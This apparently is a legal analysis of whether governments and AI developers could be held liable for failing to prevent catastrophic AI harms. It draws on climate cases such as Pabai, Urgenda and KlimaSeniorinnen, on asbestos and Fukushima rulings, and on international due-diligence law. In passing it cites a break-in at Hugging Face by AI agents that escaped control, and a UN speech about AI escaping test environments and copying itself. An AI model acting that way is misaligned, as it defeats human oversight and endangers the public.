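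A second claim, about delayed and inadequate funding for seawalls, also failed. Deciding which level of government should pay for the seawalls was core policy too, and the Commonwealth had eventually provided all the money the local council requested.

Wigney was careful not to excuse the targets. He wrote that until the law changed, the islanders' only real options were "public advocacy and protest, and ultimately recourse via the ballot box".

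People suing over AI would have a weaker case than climate plaintiffs in some ways. Climate scientists can calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes 1.5°C, but nobody can calculate how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to release. Causation might be easier to prove, though, because every country's emissions add to the same warming, while an AI attack could result from a single developer's model.

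### *Sharma* and the 2026 appeal

Wigney relied heavily on an earlier climate case, *Sharma*. In 2021 a judge ruled that Australia's environment minister owed the country's children a duty of care when deciding whether to approve the extension of a coal mine. *Federal Court Judgments*, by Bush, LoSurdo and colleagues, calls this finding the first of its kind in the world. Three appeal judges unanimously reversed the ruling in 2022, but for different reasons. Chief Justice James Allsop thought the duty would draw courts into core policy. Justice Jonathan Beach thought courts could deal with policy when deciding whether the minister had breached the duty, but rejected the claim on other grounds.

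That disagreement is central to the islanders' appeal, filed in December 2025. In their *Appellants' Submissions* (2026), Pabai and Kabai argue that a court should normally consider policy at the breach stage, once it knows exactly what the government is accused of. They accept that claims about policy would still be hard to win, since a court could give the government a lot of freedom in deciding what was reasonable. They also say they are not asking judges to invent a climate policy, because Australia had already adopted one when it joined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

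The Commonwealth of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026) replies that it is hard to imagine a clearer example of core policy. The cabinet set the targets, and its deliberations are confidential, so a court would have to judge the targets without the key documents. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Parliament also wrote the 2022 target into a statute, so on the islanders' theory, passing an act could be negligent. But in their main submissions on appeal, the islanders challenge only the targets of 2015, 2020 and 2021, so this last point is less damaging to their case than it sounds.

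The two sides also disagree about whether a court has any standard to apply. In Pabai and Kabai's *Appellants' Reply* (2026), the islanders deny that the science would leave only one possible target. Scientists had identified three broad methods of dividing the remaining emissions among countries, and a government could choose between them for economic or political reasons. But an expert whose evidence Wigney accepted had calculated that Australia's 2015 and 2022 targets were too low under even the most generous method. This is the islanders' best argument, because a judge may be able to find that a target falls outside any defensible range without deciding which target is best.

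On causation, the islanders rely on *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a 1956 British case about a worker who developed a lung disease after inhaling silica dust from several sources. His employer was at fault for only some of the dust, but was still liable because that dust had contributed materially to the disease. The islanders say greenhouse gases build up in the same way. According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Respondent's Outline of Oral Submissions* (2026), Australia's contribution was too small to count, and neither domestic nor international law obliges a country to meet its target. The islanders answer that the government had modelled what different targets would cost the economy, which would have been pointless if it did not intend to meet its target.

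The Full Federal Court heard the appeal in mid-2026 and does not appear to have decided it. The Australian Climate Case's campaign page, *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, still described the appeal as under way on 2 December 2026. A win for the islanders on the policy point would make it easier to bring a claim over AI but would not remove the problem of omissions. The islanders argue that setting a weak target was a positive act, and a government that makes no AI rules may not have done anything comparable.

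### *Urgenda*

Dutch courts reached the opposite result on similar facts. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Netherlands over its climate policy, and in 2015 the district court in The Hague ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The state was then on course for 17 percent at most. The court based its order on the duty of care in the Dutch Civil Code, which it interpreted partly using a 1965 case about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. Under that case, judges weigh much the same factors as in Learned Hand's test.

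*Urgenda* began as a negligence case, but the appeal court in 2018 and the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld the order based on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Similarly, in the Torres Strait dispute, the negligence claim failed but a separate complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee succeeded, according to infojustice (2025).

Two features of *Urgenda* made it easier to win than *Pabai*. Urgenda sought an order rather than compensation, so it did not have to trace anyone's injury to Dutch emissions. It could also rely on specific figures, because climate scientists had concluded that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and the Dutch government had itself aimed for 30 percent before lowering its target. The courts left the state free to choose how to reach 25 percent, so they could say they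 were not ordering parliament to pass any particular law.

A similar claim about AI would lack such a number. If a judge ordered a government to "reduce the risk from frontier AI", nobody could tell whether it had complied. An order to assess the risk by a certain date, or to decide whether to require safety tests and publish the reasons, would be easier to enforce.

### Asbestos in France and Japan

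French and Japanese courts have ordered the state to compensate people for its failure to regulate private companies. In March 2004 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, decided four cases about workers who had inhaled asbestos dust. It held that authorities responsible for preventing risks at work must stay informed of the dangers, commission studies if necessary, and take the most suitable measures to limit or remove those dangers.

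The French state had known for decades that asbestos could kill, but it set no specific limits on exposure until 1977. It did not check whether those limits protected workers until the mid-1990s, and it banned asbestos only from 1997. The court found the state at fault both for the delay in setting limits and for the later failure to check them. A government could therefore be liable in France for passing a weak rule and never finding out whether it worked.

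Japan's State Redress Act makes the state liable for harm that officials unlawfully cause through negligence. The country's Supreme Court has held that failing to use a regulatory power is unlawful if the failure is extremely unreasonable in light of the law's purpose and the circumstances. Workers from small asbestos factories in Sennan, near Osaka, met this demanding test in 2014. The court found that by May 1958 the government knew how serious asbestos-related disease was, and that ventilation equipment to remove the dust was available. The government should have required the equipment then, but didn't until 1971.

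In 2021 the court also held the state liable to construction workers because, for almost three decades, the state had not properly required asbestos warnings and the use of masks. The ruling covered self-employed builders as well as employees, so the state could not avoid liability by arguing that labour law protected only people with an employer.

Asbestos was an unusually good case for claimants. Doctors could identify the diseases it caused, thousands of people had them, and the precautions were known and fairly cheap. Labour laws already gave the French and Japanese governments the power to act. A claim about AI might fail on each of these points, particularly if it concerned the first disaster of its kind.

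### Fukushima

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster was closer to the kind of catastrophe people fear from AI, and the claimants who sued the state over it lost. A government earthquake panel had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could strike the coast near the plant. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, but it did not build new defences and the government did not order any. The claimants were about 3,700 people who had fled or suffered from the disaster.

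In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one against Fukushima evacuees who had sued the government, without deciding whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO, the plant's operator, to prepare for the wave TEPCO had calculated, the company would probably have built a sea wall to match. But the real earthquake was much stronger than the predicted one, and the water came from a wider range of directions, so the majority thought the tsunami would have flooded the plant anyway.

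Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought that a competent regulator would have required other measures besides a wall, such as watertight doors to protect the emergency power supply, and that these would probably have prevented the accident. His argument is convincing, because an engineer who knows that a forecast is uncertain designs a nuclear plant to survive a larger wave than the one forecast.

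The majority's reasoning makes it harder to sue a government for failing to regulate a new technology. Regulators tend to prepare for a particular danger, and the disaster that happens is usually somewhat different. A government that ignored a warning about one kind of AI attack could argue that the rule it failed to make would not have stopped the different kind that occurred. A claimant would also find it harder to prove what a good rule would have required if the government had done little to study the danger.

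### Whether judges should decide

Many people think courts are right to stay out of these disputes. Deciding how strictly to regulate AI means choosing between the interests of patients, workers, companies and potential victims, most of whom are not in the courtroom. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they can't remove judges. Judges also hear only the evidence that two sides present about one disaster, and hindsight can bias their judgment. Taxpayers pay any damages, and the money may come from the same budget as the safety measures.

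The legal scholar Liz Hicks (2025), in *'Climate Overloading' and Separation of Powers Arguments*, replies that "core policy" is too vague for this purpose. Almost every government decision affects a budget, and Australian judges have admitted that they cannot clearly separate policy from operations. Hicks thinks governments win by "climate overloading", or turning a specific question into one about climate policy as a whole. A judge who cannot say what Australia should do about climate change may still be able to say whether ministers considered the science before setting a target.

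The same could happen with AI. A court would struggle to decide whether a national AI strategy was reasonable. It could much more easily decide whether a department acted reasonably when it received test results showing that a model could help make a pathogen and filed them without reading them. Hicks, like the islanders, wants courts to consider a government's special position when they decide whether it was careless, instead of denying that it owed any duty.

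Elections are also a weak remedy for some victims. Only a few thousand people live on the Torres Strait Islands, too few to change a national election, and foreigners and children cannot vote. The problem is worse for extreme risks, because voters may not learn that a government was careless until after the catastrophe.

These replies support a more modest role for courts than designing AI regulation, which they do not justify. Courts could ask whether a government considered the evidence and had a reason for what it did, as they already do where a statute sets out what officials must consider. *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the court struck down the expansion's approval in October 2026 because emissions from burning the coal overseas had not been properly scrutinized. But a government that has passed no AI statute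 has not given courts a list of required considerations to enforce.

### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into the network that links 40 private hospitals. Doctors lose access to patient records and laboratory results for six days, and 30 patients die. For four years, officials had received test results showing that models could carry out such attacks but had made no binding rules. Experts agree that a proposed rule requiring developers to test for this ability and block it would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the attack. The families sue the national government. To keep the comparison simple, assume that no AI law applies in any of the four countries, not even the EU's AI Act in France.

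The American families would probably lose on the first element, duty. They could not name a private person with a similar duty to regulate developers, and even if they could, the discretionary function exception would bar the claim. *DeShaney* would defeat a constitutional claim because the attackers were private criminals. In Australia, a judge following *Pabai* would hold that the decision not to regulate was core policy and that the government owed the families no duty of care.

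Under French law, the families would have to show that the state was at fault for not using a power it had, but they would not need to establish a duty of care in the same sense. The 2004 rulings relied on the state's specific responsibility for safety at work, which does not cover hospital patients, so the families would need another basis. They might cite the *Labonne* case of 1919, in which the Conseil d'État accepted that the executive could introduce driving licences by decree, without a statute, to protect public safety. The government would answer that restricting a whole industry is a matter for parliament.

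The Japanese families would have a similar difficulty. The asbestos rulings were about ministers who failed to use powers they already had, and if no statute let a minister regulate AI models, the minister would have had no such power to use. The families could instead claim that parliament had failed to legislate. In 2005 the Supreme Court awarded ¥5,000 each to citizens abroad whom the law had prevented from voting, but it limited such claims to cases where legislation is clearly essential to a constitutional right and parliament has delayed for a long time without good reason. The lack of an AI safety law would be unlikely to qualify.

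If the families got past this stage, breach would be easier to prove. Ignoring test results for four years looks careless, and the cost of the proposed rule was probably small compared with 30 deaths. An Australian court would let the government show that it had reasonably given weight to other interests. A French court would ask whether officials had kept themselves informed and acted on what they learned, which is close to the families' complaint. A Japanese court would ask when a workable test became available, as the court in Sennan did about ventilation. If developers had had a reliable test for only the last six months, the court would count a delay of six months rather than four years.

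Causation would defeat most of the remaining claims. American and Australian courts would generally find a 40 percent chance of preventing the deaths too low, because it is under half. *Bonnington* would not help much, because it applies where a breach adds to the harm, and the missing rule would either have stopped the attack or not. Japanese courts require a high degree of probability, so the families might lose there even if the chance were 60 percent.

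French courts can compensate people for the loss of a chance. If a family's loss came to €500,000 and the state's fault deprived the victim of a 40 percent chance of avoiding the attack, a court could award €200,000. The state would argue that the criminals directly caused the deaths and that its own failure was too remote. The families could answer that the Conseil d'État held the state liable for harm from asbestos even though employers had exposed the workers to it.

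The last element, damage, would be fairly easy to establish, because all four legal systems compensate families for a wrongful death. The families' best chance would therefore be in France, where they might recover part of their losses if they could persuade a court that the government already had the power to make the rule.

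## Duties under human rights law and between states

If the families of the hospital victims lost in their national courts, some could still complain under a human rights treaty. All the major treaties protect the right to life, and the courts and committees that interpret them agree that this right includes positive obligations, which are duties to act. A state must take reasonable steps to protect people from murderers, dangerous industries and natural disasters. These courts have no rule against reviewing core policy, although they let governments choose how to protect people.

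Human rights law mostly concerns what a state owes to people in its own territory. Another body of law covers what states owe one another, which matters for AI because a model built in California could contribute to deaths in Kenya.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

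1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction against grave threats of any kind.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
3. Read together with precaution, this duty covers grave threats whose probability nobody knows.
4. AI might cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

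So states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

They combine the two areas of law partly because it is hard to find an international court with jurisdiction over precaution alone, whereas human rights treaties have their own courts and committees. They do not specify what the regulation should contain.

Lawyers widely accept the second step, but the first and third are much more doubtful because most of the authorities for them come from environmental law.

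### Precaution outside environmental law

States have written the precautionary principle into treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, fisheries and biodiversity. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards making" it part of customary law, which binds all states because they consistently act as if they are bound by it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to public health and technology. The EU's courts, for example, apply it to medicines and consumer products.

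But their own footnotes contain good evidence against this step. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general or customary principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment.

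Much of the evidence from outside environmental law also concerns what states may do rather than what they must do. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That ruling would help the EU defend its AI Act against a trade complaint, but it wouldn't oblige a country without an AI law to pass one. The EU's top court went further in a case about e-cigarettes, holding that the EU's legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about a possible health risk. That judgment is one of the best authorities for the first step, but EU law binds only the EU and its members, which already have an AI law.

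Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them. They acknowledge that this reading of precaution does not have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, declined to shift the burden of proof in this way when Argentina complained about a pulp mill in Uruguay.

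The first step is therefore unproven in the general form the argument uses. The conclusion could still hold without it if the right to life by itself covers uncertain threats.

### Reasonably foreseeable threats

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty with more than 170 parties, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the treaty and explains it in "general comments", which are influential but not binding. *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, says that states must pass any appropriate laws to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. However, the duty only requires reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state.

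The comment says that states should, when necessary, have plans for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services, which would include the attack on the hospital network. It also says they must take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorists. This is a better basis than a general principle of precaution for regulating models that could help someone make a pathogen. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution, which binds every member state, also requires laws to keep biological weapons from terrorists, though it was written with laboratories and materials in mind rather than AI models.

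The comment mentions precaution only once, in a paragraph about the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that courts should interpret the right to life so that it protects people in practice. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that waiting until the last minute would mean acting too late. That is a good reason to act before a threat is imminent, but it doesn't establish how much evidence of a threat a government needs before acting.

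They also cite the Torres Strait Islanders' complaint to the same committee, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), to show that a threat to life can be years away. The islanders said that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered this threat but rejected the claim under the right to life because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. The islanders won on their rights to home life and to their culture. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI. That argument is weaker for AI because relocation can't protect people from human extinction, and it is weaker still if models are improving as quickly as METR estimates.

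### The teacher and the police

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 European countries, set a stricter test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police knew of worrying incidents but hadn't arrested the teacher when he shot Ahmet and killed his father. The court held that a state violates the right to life in such a case only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person or people, and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The Osmans lost this part of their case because they couldn't show that the police should have realized how dangerous the teacher was.

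A claim about extinction from AI would almost certainly fail this test, because nobody can name the person who will cause the disaster or say that it is about to happen. But the court designed the test for police officers who must decide whether one person is in danger, and treats dangerous industries differently.

### The rubbish tip and the mudslide

According to Lexploria, a legal research service, an expert report warned in May 1991 that nobody had taken measures to prevent an explosion of methane from a rubbish tip surrounded by a slum in Istanbul. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, and the resulting landslide killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The court treated the risk as "immediate" although it had existed for years, because the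 tip had kept operating in the same dangerous condition.

Four years later, in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights again found a violation. The case concerned Tyrnauz, a Russian town where mudslides happen regularly in summer. One in 1999 damaged the dam that protected the town. Over the next year, the regional authorities received four warnings, three of them from the institute that monitored the mountains. The institute asked them to repair the dam or, failing that, to set up observation posts that could raise the alarm. The authorities did neither, and in July 2000 another mudslide killed eight people. The judges noted that the government found money for new defences only after the disaster.

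In *Budayeva*, the court repeated a list from the Turkish case of what a state must do about dangerous activities. Its regulations must suit the special features of the activity, particularly the number of lives it could put at risk. They must:

- govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity;
- compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people;
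- respect the public's right to information about the danger;
- provide procedures for finding faults in the process and errors by the people responsible.

If people die, the state must also investigate properly.

This list supports Druzin and colleagues in two ways. The court said the duty applies to any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", so it covers private AI companies. It also said states deserve more leeway over natural disasters than over man-made dangers, so if Russia had to prepare for a mudslide, a state should have at least as strong a duty to prepare for an accident in an industry it can regulate.

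The court still lets states choose their methods. In *Budayeva* it asked whether Russia had protected the town in some other way, perhaps by restricting building there, and found that it had done nothing. A government that decided against licences for AI but tested models itself and could halt a dangerous release would have a much better defence than Russia had. The US federal government's voluntary tests would help its defence somewhat, but it has no power to halt a release on safety grounds.

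### Where the analogy fails

The analogy between AI and the rubbish-tip and mudslide cases is weakest on foreseeability. Engineers already knew that rotting rubbish gives off explosive methane, and mudslides had hit Tyrnauz before. AI has no such record of catastrophe. In both cases, the people at risk also lived in a particular slum or town, while an AI catastrophe could happen anywhere.

The remedies were also obvious. Turkey could have installed equipment to extract the gas, and Russia could have posted observers on the mountain. The Russian authorities had received a list of the necessary work. Experts have not agreed on such a list for preventing extinction from AI, and the case law doesn't require a government to adopt a measure merely because it might help.

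The authorities in these cases also had information that the victims lacked. In *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, as quoted in swarb.co.uk's summary, the court observed that public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to work out what caused such an accident. With frontier AI, the developers usually know most, which makes it harder to show that a government knew of a danger. It is also a good reason to require developers to share what they know.

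*Vilnes v. Norway* (2013), a case about North Sea divers, may be a better analogy. Private diving companies used different tables to decide how quickly divers could return to normal pressure. Faster decompression saved money, and the companies treated their tables as business secrets. Scientists disagreed at the time about the long-term harm. The European Court held that Norway had violated the divers' right to private life by failing to ensure they received the information they needed to judge the risk. It rejected their claim under the right to life. AI also involves a secretive industry, commercial pressure and unsettled science, but the divers faced known kinds of injury, and Norway only had to ensure they were informed.

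As with Grenfell, the comparison is strongest for a specific danger that officials already know about. A government that ignored repeated warnings from its own laboratory about a model's ability to help with pathogens would be in a position close to Russia's. Its legal position would be much stronger if it had only failed to act on the general possibility of extinction, even if that failure was a terrible mistake.

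### Who counts as a victim

The Turkish and Russian claimants sued after people had died. A claim about extinction has to be brought before the harm occurs, but human rights courts usually hear only from people who are already victims in some sense. In the leading case on this problem, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), four older Swiss women and an association with more than 2,000 members argued that Switzerland's climate policy was too weak to protect them from deadly heatwaves.

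The European Court rejected the four women's complaints because none of them had shown that she faced especially intense effects of climate change and urgently needed protection from them. The Court requires this of individuals in climate cases so that people can't challenge a policy on everyone's behalf merely because they dislike it.

The court did accept the association's complaint. An association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, works to defend the rights of people threatened by climate change, and genuinely represents them. It doesn't need to show that any of its members would individually qualify as a victim. The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had set no carbon budget or similar limit on its emissions and had missed an earlier target.

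An AI safety association in London might try to bring a similar claim against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. It would first have to use the British courts, which can apply the same rights, and it would have to persuade judges to extend a rule that the European Court justified by the special features of climate change. The strongest argument for extending the rule is that a threat to everyone singles nobody out, so a technology that could kill all of humanity may have no victims under the test for individuals, even though a factory that endangers one street does. The association would still need to show that the threat was serious and that Britain's response was inadequate, without the kind of scientific consensus that helped the Swiss women.

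The European Court's test for causation is easier for claimants to meet than the ordinary negligence rule. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it held that it was enough for reasonable measures to have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The claimants didn't have to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the state's failure. A claim that the state should have adopted a rule with a 40 percent chance of stopping the hospital attack would probably meet this standard, although it would fail in an American or Australian negligence case. Dutch courts had already relied on the European Convention on Human Rights in *Urgenda*.

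*Budayeva* shows that causation can still matter. The court accepted that the missing precautions had contributed to a death and several injuries, but it didn't hold Russia responsible for the full value of the ruined flats. An alarm would have given people time to leave, but it could not have prevented the damage to the buildings.

### Whether the United States is in breach

In 2023, some advocates applied the same reasoning to the United States, arguing that it was probably violating Article 6 of the ICCPR, which it ratified in 1992. They said the risk was foreseeable because the White House had acknowledged it in writing in 2023. They also said the treaty requires adequate preventive measures, which they identified from the European Court's list, and that the United States had not regulated the licensing, operation, security and supervision of AI development.

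The argument that these risks are foreseeable is stronger now than in 2023, when it relied on a phrase in a research plan and the public's surprise at ChatGPT. Those showed that AI was improving, but not that it was deadly. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, at least of the danger from AI agents that escape control.

The last step is harder to defend. The European Court's judgments don't bind the United States, and the UN committee has never said that "adequate preventive measures" include everything on that list. Someone would also have to show that the burden of licensing was proportionate, whereas the advocates assumed that licensing would be easy for any government.

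The US government also rejects two of the premises, the duty to control private parties and the duty to people abroad. It disputed both in 2017, when the committee consulted governments about its draft comment. In *Observations of the United States of America* (2014), it had already objected to similar claims about private parties in a draft on the right to liberty.

The dispute about people abroad is over how to read Article 2, which covers people within a state's territory "and" subject to its jurisdiction. The United States says a person must meet both conditions, while the committee thinks either is enough. The committee's comment extends the duty to people abroad whose right to life a state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) describes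 this as arguably expanding the usual test of whether the state controls the person. During the drafting, Shany acknowledged that the committee's earlier criticism of the United States had not specifically used similar wording, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's meeting record.

The United States has the more natural reading of the word "and". But winning this point would help it little with catastrophic AI risks, because a disaster large enough to kill people in Kenya could easily kill Americans too, and the treaty plainly protects them. According to Just Security, a legal website, the United States also accepts that customary human rights law applies abroad, though it denies that this treaty does.

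The objection about private companies is more important. If the treaty restrained only the government's own conduct, it would require no AI regulation. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which obliges states to "ensure" rights as well as respect them and says that the law "shall" protect the right to life. A country that didn't outlaw murder by private citizens would surely violate it. The United States has a better case if it accepts some duty to regulate private conduct but denies that the duty extends to industries whose dangers are still uncertain.

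Even if the argument for a duty were convincing, the duty would be difficult to enforce. When the United States ratified the treaty, it declared that the main articles were not "self-executing", so American courts don't apply them without further legislation. The United States also never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

### Preventing harm to other states

A state must not let people use its territory to cause serious harm to other countries. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but an international tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible and had to make sure the damage stopped.

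This duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable effort rather than guaranteed success. A state that makes sensible rules and enforces them has done its duty even if a company evades them and causes harm. A state must do more when the possible harm is worse and when it has more money and expertise.

The ICJ applied these ideas to climate change in July 2025, in an opinion the UN General Assembly requested after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously held that customary law obliges every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. They called the standard "stringent" because the threat is so serious. States have to regulate private companies as well as their own agencies, and a state that doesn't can be responsible for that failure, even though the companies produced the emissions.

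The court also said that a state does not meet the standard if it disregards "plausible indications" of a risk, even if the scientific evidence is incomplete. The phrase comes from the 2011 opinion on seabed mining, on which Druzin and colleagues also rely. This test is much easier to satisfy than *Osman*'s "real and immediate risk". When tests cannot rule out that an AI model could help with biological weapons, that is surely a plausible indication of risk, and so is a break-in at another company by a group of AI agents.

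A plausible indication of risk requires a state to take the risk seriously, but not to impose a ban. Taking it seriously might mean investigating the risk, making developers assess it, and warning other countries. A government that did all this and then chose fairly light rules might well have shown due diligence.

The "stringent" standard would be harder to apply to AI. The court set it in light of government-approved scientific assessments that showed both the cause of the harm and how to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* plays a somewhat similar role for AI, but its contributors disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. On the other hand, a threat to all human life would seem to deserve at least as much care as a threat to the climate.

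### Whether the duty extends beyond the environment

In its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ described a general duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against the rights of other states. Mines off the Albanian coast had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The case is the best reply to a state that accepts the smelter and pulp mill decisions and the climate opinion but denies that they apply to AI, as it could, because all three concerned the environment. But Albania knew of a specific danger in a specific place, so the case doesn't establish a duty to investigate uncertain dangers.

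Governments have disagreed about a similar extension to cyberattacks. Several European countries say that a state must use due diligence to stop hackers on its territory from seriously harming others. The United States and the United Kingdom have doubted that customary law contains such a rule for cyberspace, and the UN's agreed text describes it as a voluntary norm. A government that denies a duty to stop known hackers is unlikely to accept a duty to regulate a developer whose model might someday help them.

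The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took a broader view of hazardous activities in its 2001 draft rules on preventing harm across borders. The rules cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm. Frontier AI seems to fit that description closely. States would have to require authorization for such activities, assess the risks and notify the countries that might suffer. However, the rules apply only to harm through "physical consequences", a limit the commission set to exclude things like economic policy. An engineered virus that spread from one country to another would qualify more easily than a cyberattack that shut down foreign banks. The draft rules are not a treaty, although some reflect customary law.

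A pandemic might even count as environmental harm. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that the environment includes people's living space and health. If so, a state might have broken the duty as it now stands by letting a developer release a model that helped terrorists start a pandemic. Loss of control over an AI system would be a harder case, particularly if the damage occurred entirely on computers.

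The general duty not to tolerate known threats to other states probably covers AI. The more demanding duties to assess uncertain risks and regulate in advance are well established only for the environment. A court could reasonably extend them to AI, but it would be developing the law rather than applying a settled rule.

### Which states and which courts

A duty to prevent harm across borders would bind the United States most, because it governs most of the leading developers. China would come second. Britain and France also have important AI companies. Countries that only supply equipment, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, would have a weaker duty because they have less control over how anyone uses AI. They could still restrict exports to a developer they knew to be reckless.

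The states with the most control over advanced AI are also among the hardest to sue. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but never ratified it. The United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given general consent either. Neither state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The table shows the main ways to bring a complaint about AI.

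| Route | Who can start it | United States | China | United Kingdom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Victims, some associations and member states | No | No | Yes | Binding judgment |
| UN Human Rights Committee, individual complaint | Victims | No | No | No | Non-binding findings |
| UN Human Rights Committee, complaint by a state | A state that also accepts the procedure | Yes | No | Yes | Conciliation and a report |
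| ICJ, dispute between states | A state | Only with its consent | Only with its consent | Yes, with exceptions | Binding judgment |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | UN General Assembly and some other UN bodies | No consent needed | No consent needed | No consent needed | Non-binding opinion |

The advocates who accuse the United States of violating Article 6 point to the third route, because the United States has agreed that other states may bring complaints against it. The committee would try to arrange a friendly settlement. If that failed, it could report only the facts and the two sides' arguments, and couldn't declare a violation. Few governments would risk a quarrel with the United States for such a limited result.

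Foreign victims would also struggle in the European Court. On the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court refused to hear a claim by young people from Portugal against dozens of other European states over their emissions. It held that a state doesn't have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its emissions affect them. A claim by a Kenyan whose relatives died in an attack that used a British AI model would probably fail for the same reason.

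An advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice is the most promising route, since the UN General Assembly could request one without the consent of the United States or China. It also wouldn't require a victim. The judges could say whether the duty of due diligence applies to AI and what it requires, but they couldn't order any state to pass a law.

### What a ruling could achieve

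A binding judgment doesn't guarantee that a state will change its policy. A few months after Switzerland lost *KlimaSeniorinnen* at the European Court of Human Rights, its parliament declared that the country was already doing enough on climate change, and the government broadly agreed. Other European governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, but they can't change Swiss law themselves.

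Courts have had more success with modest orders. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused but, citing "prudence and caution", ordered the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks and work together to prevent pollution. A similar order about AI might require a state to tell its neighbours about dangerous test results and serious incidents. Judges could make such an order without deciding how safe a model must be.

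A ruling can also affect states that were not involved in the case. National judges may use it to interpret their own law, and a minister who wants stricter rules can cite it against colleagues who say the state has no duty to act. But a ruling that rejected any duty would help those colleagues just as much, which is a good reason not to bring a weak case first.

Political agreement could make these duties much clearer. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, called for independent verification and said that countries hosting AI or involved in its supply chains should, "at a minimum", agree on red lines. He described AI that escapes its test environment as "too powerful", a remark that Katanich (2026), in *UN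 rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, linked to the Hugging Face break-in.

Türk was making a political appeal. He has no power to decide legal disputes, and in the part of his speech about AI he didn't accuse any state of violating a treaty. But the kind of red lines he wants could become part of the law, because courts look to agreed international standards when deciding whether a state has shown due diligence. For example, if governments agreed that no company may run a model that can copy itself onto outside computers, a court could ask whether a state had enforced that rule.

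## What developers owe to the public

Companies that build frontier AI already have legal duties to the public. Negligence law requires almost everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people, and it applied to AI developers before any legislature passed a law about them. If the threat of lawsuits made developers careful enough, a government could meet much of its own duty to protect people by keeping its courts open to those lawsuits.

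### Ordinary negligence

A developer is in a much weaker legal position than a government, because the developer made the model that caused the harm, while the government only failed to prevent it. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it covers a hospital patient who has never used a chatbot as well as the developer's own subscribers.

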